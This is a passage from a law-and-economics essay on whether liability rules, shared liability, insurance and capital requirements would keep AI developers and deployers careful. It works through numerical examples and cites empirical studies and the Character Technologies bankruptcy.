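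Lender liability can backfire, as the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995. Suppose a startup with no money of its own borrows $1 million to launch an agent. It will have $3 million if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. The owner could lower the chance of an accident from 10% to 6% with extra work that she would do for no less than $70,000, but the lender can't tell whether she has done it.

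If the lender isn't liable, it can break even by asking for about $1.06 million back. The owner keeps $1.94 million if all goes well, and an extra 4% chance of keeping it is worth about $77,000, so she does the work. If the law makes the lender pay victims $5 million after an accident, the lender has to ask for about $1.38 million, even if it expects her to be careful. The owner would then keep only $1.62 million, and an extra 4% chance of that is worth about $65,000, so she doesn't do the work and there are more accidents, although victims are better off after one.

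The result reverses if the lender can see what the owner does. Her extra work would reduce the lender's expected liability by $200,000, so the lender would make that work a condition of the loan. A bank that finances a warehouse full of chips probably can't judge a safety test, but a cloud provider that lends computing power to a startup might be able to, since it runs the machines.

The remaining candidates for liability are a firm's principals, the people and businesses it works for. Unlike an employer, a business that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs. A bank that wants to use a risky AI agent therefore has a reason to hire a contractor with only $1 million in assets to run it. Making the bank liable would give it a reason to choose a careful contractor and check its work. But the bank may know less about the model than the contractor, and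 its easiest response would be to stop hiring small firms, including careful ones.

Shavell also considers direct safety regulation, which works only as well as the regulator understands the risk, and criminal penalties, which can deter people with no money. The other main options are minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance. He warns that compulsory insurance can make policyholders less careful if insurers can't observe what they do.

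### When only one of the liable parties can pay

Joint and several liability makes solvent parties cover an insolvent party's share of the damages. But Kornhauser and Revesz found in 1990 that when some parties may be insolvent, neither this rule nor several-only liability is always the better deterrent.

The freight example shows how each rule can fail. Suppose liability is strict, the developer and the deployer each owe half of a $10 million loss, and the deployer has only $1 million. Under either rule, the deployer won't pay $130,000 for monitoring that saves it just $30,000. The developer's choice depends on its wealth and the precaution.

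| | Several-only liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has $50 million and can test for $300,000 | Owes $5 million, so testing saves it $200,000 and it doesn't test | Owes $9 million, so testing saves it $360,000 and it tests |
| The developer has $6 million and can pay $80,000 for backups that cut the loss to $8 million | Owes $5 million without backups and $4 million with them, saves $100,000 a year and buys them | Owes $9 million without backups and $7 million with them, can't pay either sum and doesn't buy them |

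Both precautions are worth taking, since testing prevents $400,000 of expected harm and the backups prevent $200,000. If the developer is rich, the deployer's inability to pay helps under joint and several liability, because the developer bears nearly the whole loss and liability is hardly diluted. If the developer is poorer, the deployer's unpaid share makes the developer insolvent too, after which it has no reason to make the accident smaller.

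Victims always recover at least as much under joint and several liability, so the disagreement is only about how the rule affects the care parties take. In the second row, a warehouse with a $10 million loss would collect $7 million instead of $6 million.

An AI entity with an empty fund is like the poor deployer in this example. Joint and several liability would return the entity's share to a large developer that could pay it, but if the developer were a startup, the rule would add to a bill it already couldn't pay. A legislature that relied on this rule to keep AI entities from leaving victims uncompensated would therefore depend on the humans behind those entities having enough money.

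### Evidence from hazardous industries

Economists have looked for these effects in industries where accidents and waste can cost more than the responsible firms can pay. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied whether companies separated dangerous tasks from the rest of their business to avoid paying damages. They examined how many small corporations entered risky sectors after American liability rules changed in the early 1970s, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

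An effect this large would be remarkable, but comparing sectors over time cannot easily separate the effect of liability from other changes in hazardous industries in the 1970s. For example, new safety and environmental rules also often treated small firms more gently. The hazards were diseases that appeared long after exposure, which gave a small firm years to pay out its profits and close. A chatbot's effect on a child's health might also take years to show, but many AI harms, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, come to light within days. An owner could close an AI entity just as quickly.

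*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared unintended toxic releases across American states and over time. Many states have passed their own versions of the federal Superfund law on cleaning up hazardous waste, and some imposed strict liability on polluters at different times. States with serious spills may be the most likely to adopt strict liability, which would make the law look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. After accounting for this, the paper found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe.

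The effect varied with firm size. Small firms, whose lack of assets partly shelters them from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes. But their number had not necessarily grown in response, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier study's 20% increase in small corporations. The two studies cover different laws and periods, so both could be right, but the later one suggests that risk may move to existing small firms without anyone setting up new ones. AI developers could easily shift risk this way by licensing a risky application to a small firm willing to run it.

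The closest parallel to creating an AI entity is the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which limited when a parent company must pay to clean up pollution from its subsidiary's plant. Before then, some federal appeals courts held parents liable more readily than others did, so the ruling newly protected parents in those courts' regions and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the change in emissions at subsidiaries of the newly protected parents with the change at other subsidiaries over the same period, which removes any trend that affected both groups alike.

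Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% more at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. These subsidiaries had invested less in reducing pollution, and the researchers found no evidence that production had changed or moved between plants. The increase was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts. Sussman (2019), commenting on the paper in *Discussion*, put the fall in production-related abatement at 15% to 17%.

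This is the best evidence that a stronger shield for owners reduces care, because the Court changed the shield and little else. But the effect is smaller than Wagner's prediction that an electronic person would destroy all incentive to take care. Plants still had to obey environmental regulations, parent companies could still be liable if they ran a plant themselves, and the ruling only strengthened an existing shield. AI developers face far less regulation than chemical plants do, and nobody publishes annual figures on the harm their systems cause. Developers can also cut a testing budget faster than a plant can remove a filter. A stronger shield should reduce care in AI too, but the 5% to 9% estimate could be much too low.

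Another study found that each additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This doesn't show that an extra layer makes a given plant dirtier, because companies may put their dirtiest plants at the bottom of the hierarchy. But doing that would still keep the risk away from the parent's assets.

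### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.ai, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Families had sued the company, alleging that their teenage children had harmed or killed themselves after using its chatbots. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

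The company would have been in difficulty even if nobody had ever sued it. In its court papers, it listed high costs first and said that potential liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators added to them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from Adams's declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue from all sources never rose above $5.3 million. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

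A developer's wealth can shrink before a court awards damages, which matters to anyone relying on it to guarantee payment. Investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million. It then spent its money on computers and staff, so the sum available to claimants was shrinking long before any court could award them damages. The case is weaker evidence that developers with few assets take less care. The owners had plenty to lose while the company was worth $1 billion, so a lack of assets can't easily explain any carelessness in those years. The model predicts less care later, when the money is running out and the chatbots are still talking to millions of people.

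The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made an opening bid of $10 million for the app, models and brand.

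Both bidders won at the auction on 1 December. Disney will pay $20 million, and Smirks and Pangs raised its offer to more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of that offer is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around 31 December.

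The two bids total $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts even before any new damages. Creditors won't get all of it. If the company kept losing $8 million a month from the filing to the end of December, it would have lost about $21 million more. The lawyers, any secured lenders and anyone who lent the company money to keep going will probably collect first. Injured users usually rank with ordinary unsecured creditors, such as suppliers.

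If the company had $25 million left for unsecured creditors, including injured users, and their claims totaled $100 million, each creditor would receive 25 cents on the dollar. A family with a $10 million judgment would collect $2.5 million, plus anything the company's liability insurance paid. The actual payout could be much higher or lower, because no court has valued the outstanding claims.

Some families had already sued Google, a richer defendant. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had come from Google, which later rehired them and licensed the startup's technology. Google has said it had no part in designing or managing the chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character Technologies settled several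 of the lawsuits earlier in 2026, and Google settled alongside it that January.

The bankruptcy automatically pauses lawsuits against Character Technologies, but usually not those against other defendants. For families with pending claims, a case against Google may therefore be worth more than a much stronger case against Character Technologies, which ran the chatbots. To win, they would have to show that Google was itself responsible for the harm. Google would then have both the assets and the control that Shavell looks for.

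The sale also affects who will be liable for the chatbots from now on. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November requires the court to find that the buyer isn't liable for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale. Terms like this are normal and can help creditors, since a buyer will pay more for a business without old claims attached. Anyone the chatbots harm after the sale could sue the new owner. But that owner is an LLC formed on 13 November 2026, three days before it signed the contract. Harrison Dupré reports that its backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm that Character Technologies named only after the judge made that a condition of approving the opening bid. If the LLC has little money, a future victim would normally have to pierce the veil to recover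 money from Octave.

State attorneys general have been trying to attach conditions to any sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. On 14 October, a coalition told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, joined the coalition (State of Delaware News, *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale because the company held the private conversations of millions of users, many of them children. The company has since said it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

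## What changes in liability rules have done to care

Most American states have cut back joint and several liability, mainly between 1985 and 1992, after complaints that it encouraged lawsuits against rich defendants who had done little wrong. A typical reform let a victim collect the full loss only from a defendant who bore at least 50% of the responsibility. Because states adopted these reforms in different years, economists could check whether accidents became more or less common when the division of liability changed.

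### Births in seven states

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) uses birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 for about 2.4 million births in states that changed at least one of four tort rules. Seven of those states limited joint and several liability, though courts later struck down the limits in Illinois and Ohio. The paper compares births in the same county before and after a change, allows for a separate trend in each state, and adjusts for the mother's age, education, race and marital status.

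After a state limited joint and several liability, the share of births by caesarean section fell by 1.7 percentage points, against an average of about 22%. Complications that a doctor can sometimes prevent, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 3.5 points, or about 13%. Complications that doctors can't prevent during delivery, such as a baby in the breech position, showed no clear change. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised caesareans by 1.2 points and preventable complications by 1.6. Neither reform had a detectable effect on the babies' health at birth.

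Currie and MacLeod explain this by looking at who paid before the reform. If a doctor and a nurse both made mistakes, the patient could collect everything from the hospital, which employed the nurse and had more money. The doctor might also have to pay for the hospital staff's mistakes. In their model, a doctor's expected liability is *λ* times the cost of the doctor's own errors plus *(1 − λ)* times the cost of the hospital's errors, and the reform raises *λ*. If extra care would prevent $10,000 of liability for the doctor's own errors, it saves the doctor $6,000 when *λ* is 0.6 and $9,000 when *λ* rises to 0.9.

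Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because insurance covers nearly everything that American doctors owe, and insurers don't charge a doctor more after a claim. But doctors can't insure their time or reputation, and every payment to settle a malpractice claim against a doctor is recorded in a federal database that hospitals can search. The doctors may therefore have been responding mostly to the prospect of blame. A developer might likewise take less care if an AI entity drew attention away from it, even if the developer owed as much money as before.

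American law makes it possible to check the timing. A new limit applies only to later injuries, but when a court strikes a limit down, the old rule also governs injuries that have already happened, so doctors who expect such a ruling have a reason to change their behaviour before it comes. Preventable complications rose by about 2.5 points in the year before courts struck limits down, and showed no clear change in the year before new limits took effect. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the rise comes from Illinois and Ohio alone.

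The study covers 2.4 million births, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests because only seven states changed the rule. When Currie and MacLeod examined each reform separately, the fall in preventable complications shrank to 2.4 points and the fall in caesareans was too small to distinguish from chance. The result for complications has some support from a study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007. According to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, that study also found fewer preventable complications after states limited joint and several liability.

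### How less joint liability can mean more care

In the freight example, the developer's testing and the deployer's monitoring each prevent more harm than they cost. Suppose both are strictly liable, jointly and severally, and victims always sue the developer because it is better known. The developer could claim half the money back from the deployer but never does, because it doesn't want to sue a customer. The deployer loses nothing in an accident, so it doesn't monitor. The developer bears the whole loss, so it tests, which lowers expected harm from $1 million to $600,000.

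Suppose the state switches to several-only liability and courts assign half the loss to each firm. Victims have to sue the deployer too, so both firms take care and expected harm falls to $300,000. But if testing cost $250,000 instead of $180,000, the developer would stop testing after the switch. Only the deployer would take care, and expected harm would rise to $700,000.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, show that the result also depends on how the parties' precautions interact. A builder who supervises a subcontractor closely can catch the subcontractor's mistakes, so care by either may be enough. If both are careless and each is liable for half the loss, each is liable for less than the harm they could have prevented, so several-only liability leads to too little care. When two mechanics service the same aircraft, a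 mistake by either can cause a crash. Half the loss is then more than the harm one mechanic could have prevented while the other remained careless, so the same rule leads to too much care.

Testing and monitoring an AI agent are probably more like the builder's case, since a deployer can sometimes catch a fault the developer missed. Several-only liability would then make both firms somewhat too careless, although that could still be better than one firm taking no care.

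### Accidental deaths

Carvell and colleagues tested the effect using American death certificates from 1981 to 2004. They set aside car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. That left about 52,000 deaths a year from falls, drownings, fires and other accidents. In the largest counties in 1992, more than half of the suits over dangerous premises, defective products and similar accidents named at least two defendants.

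Limits on joint and several liability reduced the death rate by 2.8%, or 3.4% after adjusting for other tort reforms. If every state adopted such a limit, there would be roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year. Deaths fell by about 6% among children aged five or under and by 4% to 5% among people over 64, with no clear change among working-age adults. Reforms more than five years old had reduced deaths by 4.6%.

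Deaths from car crashes and overdoses did not fall, and other accidental deaths did not start falling before the reforms. Deaths outside hospitals fell too, so better hospital treatment probably doesn't explain the result. But death certificates don't record precautions, so Carvell and colleagues infer from the lower death rate that landlords, for example, did more to prevent falls.

In their 2012 version of the paper, Carvell and colleagues emphasise another way the reform could increase care. A rich defendant that owes only its own share has a reason to bring poorer defendants into court and show that they were to blame. A poor defendant that can't pay damages still loses time and pays legal fees when it is sued, so the threat of a lawsuit may make it more careful. This threat would work on a small deployer, but it wouldn't work on an AI entity unless the owner had to pay for its defence.

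### A contrary finding

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, studied much the same data up to 2000 and found no significant effect. In their main analysis, deaths were about 2% higher after states limited joint and several liability, but the difference could easily be chance. They counted overdoses as accidental deaths and did not let each state follow its own trend. When they added state trends as a check, the estimate became a 1.4% fall, which was also not significant.

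The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, and much of their disagreement is about whether to include state trends. Carvell and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because they report that without state trends, some reforms appear to change the death rate two years before they take effect.

Rubin and Shepherd also argue more broadly that less liability can save lives. It may lower the price of medicines and safety equipment and persuade more emergency doctors to practise in a state. They estimate that tort reforms as a whole were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000. Four reforms account for the lives saved, including caps on damages for pain and suffering. When the analysis controls for state trends, only the caps still show an effect, and it is weak. Their argument could still apply to AI products that prevent accidents, because a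 liability rule that makes such a product too expensive might lead to more deaths.

### When outsiders pay part of the damages

Limits on joint and several liability are an imperfect guide to the effects of AI entities. They mostly moved losses from one human defendant to another, whereas an AI entity with outside funding would reduce what the human defendants pay in total. Reform of the "collateral source rule" is a closer parallel. Under the traditional rule, an injurer pays full damages even if the victim's insurance has already covered some of the loss. Many states now let courts deduct the insurance payment, so the insurer bears part of what the injurer used to pay.

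Suppose a fall costs a tenant $100,000 and health insurance pays $40,000. A careless landlord owes $100,000 under the traditional rule and $60,000 after the reform. The landlord's incentive to repair the stairs falls by 40%, just as it would if an outside fund paid 40% of the damages.

Carvell and colleagues found that this reform raised accidental deaths by about 4.5%. Rubin and Shepherd found an increase of nearly 5% where courts could subtract the insurance payment from the award, which fell to about 3.5% when they added state trends. The two papers use overlapping data, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. But the result holds under both papers' methods, even though the difference in method leads them to disagree about joint and several liability. This is the best evidence from tort reform that outside money makes injurers less careful.

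The increase was clearest among people over 64, which fits the explanation because nearly all of them have public health insurance. But Carvell and colleagues found no effect from reforms more than four or five years old, and Currie and MacLeod found no clear effect on births. An AI entity's outside funding might therefore reduce care by less than the dilution formulas predict, or only for a few years.

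### Liability rules in the laboratory

Experiments can measure care directly and change one rule at a time. In an early one, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), participants chose how much to spend on preventing accidents. Under negligence, with the legal standard set at the right level, they met the standard for all 35 rounds. Under strict liability, they spent too much in the early rounds and too little in the later ones. In theory, both rules should have produced the same care. *An Experimental Study of Two-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1992) dealt with accidents that both the injurer and the victim can help prevent. Neither experiment divided liability between two injurers.

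In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) added real victims. They gave 180 participants in Jena, Germany, 40 tokens each for doing sums. In each of up to ten rounds, a participant could pay one token to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident wiped out another participant's 30 or 50 tokens. One version of the experiment had no liability, and the others used strict liability or negligence.

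| Rule | Predicted share of choices to pay for safety | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% |

Without liability, participants paid to protect a stranger half the time, although they had nothing to gain from it. Liability raised this rate by 16 to 20 percentage points, while the model predicted a rise of 100. The increase seems to have come mainly from selfish people. Participants who rated themselves as more selfish took less care when there was no liability, but self-rated selfishness made no clear difference under either liability rule.

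These results suggest that people wouldn't stop taking care altogether if an AI entity took over all their liability. But the victims were fellow students in the same room, and a developer's managers may never meet the people their product harms. The managers also answer to investors, who would notice the cost of testing.

The experiment found no sign that people take less care when they can't pay for the whole loss. Care was about the same whether an accident cost the victim 30 tokens, which the injurer could cover, or 50, which the injurer could not. This doesn't count against Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms, because everyone had more than the formula says they needed to take care. Under strict liability, a participant needed 25 tokens (one token divided by the 4-percentage-point cut in risk), and everyone had at least 35. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment would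 also often have missed a difference of less than about 26 percentage points.

*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021) reports an experiment on dividing liability. Pairs of participants played firms that jointly caused pollution, which each could spend money to reduce. Each was liable for half the harm, but some had too few assets to pay their share. Those participants spent too little on prevention, and solvent participants paired with them spent too much.

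Several-only liability gave the better overall result when at least one firm was insolvent, and joint and several liability did better when both could pay. The second finding is odd because two solvent firms each owe the same amount under either rule. If it isn't chance, the participants must have been responding to something other than their expected payments. Garcia and colleagues also found that a dislike of unequal outcomes affected what participants spent.

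In an AI supply chain, the developer usually acts before the deployer. *Several liability with sequential care* (Jacob, Lambert and Peterle, 2022) studied pairs of people who acted in turn and shared liability for any accident. The first person took much more care than theory predicts, since in theory they should do little and leave the second to make up for it. The second tended to reciprocate with care of their own instead of choosing the cheapest response. People who acted first also spent too much on care when the second person couldn't pay. A careful developer might encourage deployers to be careful in the same way, but only if they could see how much testing it had done.

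### Money, responsibility and blame

An AI entity could make people less careful by reducing what they stand to lose, by making them feel less responsible, or by drawing blame away from them. Funding rules can address only the first of these. If people feel less responsible simply because the law holds the AI system liable, they may become less careful even when they bear the full cost.

Two laboratory studies separate the effect of money from that of other motives. *Laws and Norms* compared liability rules under strong enforcement with the same rules under enforcement too weak to deter anyone who cared only about money, and found that liability rules make people more willing to avoid harming strangers. *Unpacking Negligence Liability* distinguishes four influences that a court's ruling can combine: a person's own reluctance to cause harm, the standard the law sets, the blame for falling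 short of it, and the damages. Adding an AI entity could weaken any of these influences.

Research on people who work with machines has mostly examined responsibility and blame. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they just had to tell the machine how far to favour profit over accuracy. The reward for cheating was the same in every case, so money can't explain the difference. People seem to have found it easier to cheat when they didn't have to state the lie explicitly.

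A deployer that tells an agent to "cut costs" without saying how may feel similarly distant from what the agent does. But the experiment measured dishonesty, not carelessness, and it didn't assign any responsibility to the machine.

Sharing a decision with a machine doesn't always have this effect. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019), people played a game in which they divided money jointly with either another person or a computer. How selfishly they chose, and how responsible or guilty they felt, didn't differ significantly between the two. The way a person instructs a machine may therefore matter more than the machine's presence.

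In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, people put more of the blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the human more, which is the reverse of Baeyaert's worry that blame will move from people to AI systems. But the study didn't give the machine a legal identity or a fund, either of which might lead people to blame it more.

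| Study | Effect it bears on | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Carvell and colleagues, on deducting insurance payments | Smaller financial stake | Accidental deaths |
| Currie and MacLeod | Financial stake and blame together | Caesareans and complications |
| Angelova and colleagues | Financial stake | Payments for safety |
| Köbis and colleagues | Sense of responsibility | Honesty |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Sense of responsibility | Generosity, felt responsibility and guilt |
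| Awad and colleagues | Blame from others | Opinions about who was at fault |

None of these studies made an AI system itself liable and then measured how careful people were, and no other published experiment appears to have done so.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could adapt Angelova and colleagues' design. Each participant would assign an AI agent a task that might cost a stranger 40 tokens. Paying one token would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. The victim would always receive full compensation, but who paid it would differ between versions of the experiment.

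| Participant's share of the loss | Who pays the rest | What the precaution saves the participant (cost: 1 token) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nobody | 1.6 tokens |
| 80% | An outside fund | 1.28 tokens |
| 80% | The AI system, which the rules declare liable | 1.28 tokens |
| 50% | An outside fund | 0.8 tokens |

Cutting the participant's share from 100% to 50%, with an outside fund paying the rest, would measure the effect of money, because at 50% the precaution costs the participant more than it saves. In the two versions with an 80% share, the participant has the same amount at stake, and the precaution still saves more than it costs. If participants took less care when the rules declared the AI system liable than when a fund paid, the difference would come from a weaker sense of responsibility. To measure blame, the researchers could repeat all four versions with observers who learn of each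 accident and tell the participant how much they blame him or her.

If care varied as much between people as it did in Jena, each version of the experiment would need about 200 participants to detect a 10-point difference reliably, or about 1,600 in all. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with engineers and managers who decide how much testing an AI product gets, because students risking a few euros may not behave like a company. If care fell when the AI system was liable but not when a fund paid the same amount, requiring owners to finance their AI entities would not be enough to keep the owners careful.

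## Whether insurance and capital requirements restore care

Supporters of AI entities can answer the worry about empty funds by proposing that each entity hold capital or buy insurance before it starts work. Either requirement would help pay victims but might not make anyone more careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared how the two requirements affect care and found that compulsory insurance can improve it or make it worse, depending on what the insurer can see.

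### A minimum amount of capital

Suppose an AI entity with no other assets runs the freight company's booking agent. Testing the agent costs $180,000 a year and cuts the chance of a $10 million loss from 10% to 6%. If the entity must hold $250,000, testing reduces its expected liability by only $10,000 a year. The owner would have a financial reason to test only if the required minimum reached $4.5 million, the judgment-proof threshold for this precaution. A $250,000 minimum would encourage only cheap precautions, such as an $8,000 approval step that reduced the risk by the same amount as testing.

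To set a minimum that makes owners careful, a regulator therefore needs to know how much the important precautions cost and how well they work, and it can't learn either from the size of a typical claim.

In Shavell's model, people can't raise more money, so a minimum asset requirement works only by excluding the poorest, who would take the least care, and everyone else behaves as before. Because it also excludes some people whose activity would do more good than harm, the best minimum is always lower than the full harm the activity could cause. An AI entity's owner can usually add money, so a high minimum is less wasteful. It also gives the owner more to lose, as long as the money is the owner's own.

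Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked the model for precautions, such as backups, that make an accident less severe rather than less likely. They found that banning everyone who can't pay for the harm in full could then be the best policy.

### Premiums that fall with testing and premiums that don't

Suppose a developer with $3 million must insure itself for the full $10 million. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $1 million a year for an untested agent and $600,000 for a tested one. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone the same, and it will charge $1 million because it knows its customers gain nothing by testing.

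| The developer's position | Yearly premium without testing | Yearly premium with testing | What testing saves it (cost $180,000) | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | None | $120,000 | No |
| Full cover from an insurer that can verify testing | $1 million | $600,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Full cover from an insurer that can't | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | No |

Even the flat premium deters the developer from running an agent whose expected harm exceeds its earnings. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose $300,000 a year in damages, so it would run an agent that earned $400,000. With insurance, it would run the agent only if the agent earned more than $1 million, the expected harm from an untested agent.

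But a flat premium can also stop a careful firm from testing. A developer with $8 million and no insurance would test, because testing would save it $320,000 a year. With full cover at a flat price, the same developer would lose nothing in an accident and get no discount for testing. Economists call this moral hazard, a fall in care that comes from having insurance.

Shavell points out a less familiar kind of moral hazard, which arises even when the policy leaves a firm's own money at risk. A developer with $4.6 million, for example, has just enough at stake to make testing worthwhile. If the law requires its assets and insurance cover to total $10 million, it pays $600,000 for $6 million of cover. The premium leaves it with only $4 million to lose, so testing is now worth $160,000 to the developer, which is less than testing costs, and it stops testing.

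Shavell proves that when insurers can observe how much care firms take, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best capital requirement. When insurers can't observe this, either may be better. A capital requirement has the advantage if care matters most, because holding capital doesn't weaken the incentive to take care. If the main problem is that too many firms run risky agents, an insurance requirement is better.

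An example adapted from Shavell illustrates the second case. An agent has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million loss whatever anyone does, so the expected loss is $1 million. One firm would earn $500,000 from such an agent and another would earn $1.5 million, so only the second should run one. A capital rule strict enough to deter the first firm would have to require at least $5 million in assets, which would shut out the second if it had only $2 million. Compulsory insurance would cost each firm $1 million, so the first would drop out and the second would go ahead.

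Shavell also doubts that paying victims is enough to justify such requirements, because lawsuits are an expensive way to pay them. He cites an estimate that victims received 42% of what American defendants paid out. If he is right, an insurance requirement for AI entities needs to improve behaviour to be worth its cost.

### Who pays the premium

So far the developer has bought its own insurance. If the deployer owns the AI entity, the deployer will buy the policy, and the insurer will probably ask about things the deployer controls. In the freight example, monitoring costs $130,000 and prevents $300,000 of expected harm. The deployer will monitor if its premium rewards monitoring, but the developer won't save anything by testing.

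The insurer can change this by basing the premium on the model's risk as well as the customer's. With monitoring in place, the fair premium is $700,000 for an untested agent and $300,000 for a tested one. The deployer would pay up to $400,000 more for the tested agent, so the developer could cover the cost of testing by charging more for it. An insurer with hundreds of customers using the same model would have good reason to find out how safe it is.

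Alternatively, the insurer can pay the victim and then recover money from the developer. If it could recover half of each loss, the developer would test, as it did when the two firms shared liability equally.

Contracts often limit what a deployer's insurer can recover from the developer. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study from a Washington think tank, OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Other model developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. An insurer normally takes over only the rights of the deployer it insures, so the cap would bind it too. If the deployer paid $500,000 a year in fees, testing would save the developer just $20,000. The warehouse never agreed to a cap and could sue the developer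 for its full loss, but not once the deployer's insurer has paid it in full.

A compulsory policy that the deployer pays for could therefore protect strangers completely and still leave the developer almost no reason to test. A legislature could prevent this by making contractual limits unenforceable against an insurer that has compensated a stranger.

### Fuel tanks

The effects of compulsory cover have varied widely between industries. One of the better results comes from underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required tank owners to show they could pay for leaks. As the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* explains, owners could buy insurance covering at least $1 million per leak or join a state fund with comparable cover.

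*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Yin, Kunreuther and White, followed individual tank sites for fourteen years. Closing a state fund and switching owners to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. In one state, this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoided more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

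*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why insurers could do what regulators couldn't. Small firms escaped fines by going bankrupt and ignored safety rules because agencies couldn't afford to monitor every site. According to the summary of this study in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), leaks fell in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance. The statewide totals can't show which owners changed their behaviour, but the site-level study supports the same conclusion.

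Both studies are relevant to AI entities. A state fund pays for leaks without charging risky owners more, just as an outside fund would pay for an AI agent's accidents without charging a careless developer more. Victims of tank leaks were covered under either system, and the improvement came from charging riskier owners more.

### Oil and gas wells

Texas requires oil and gas producers to post a bond. Most buy a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer goes out of business and leaves environmental costs behind. A producer must eventually plug its wells with cement to protect groundwater, and before the bonds many small firms closed without doing so. In 2001 legislators extended the requirement to every producer. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state had set the month of each firm's renewal long before.

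Boomhower (2019), in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, reports large changes.

| Outcome in Texas | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of producers leaving the industry in a year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Unplugged wells that departing firms abandoned, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down about 25% |
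| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

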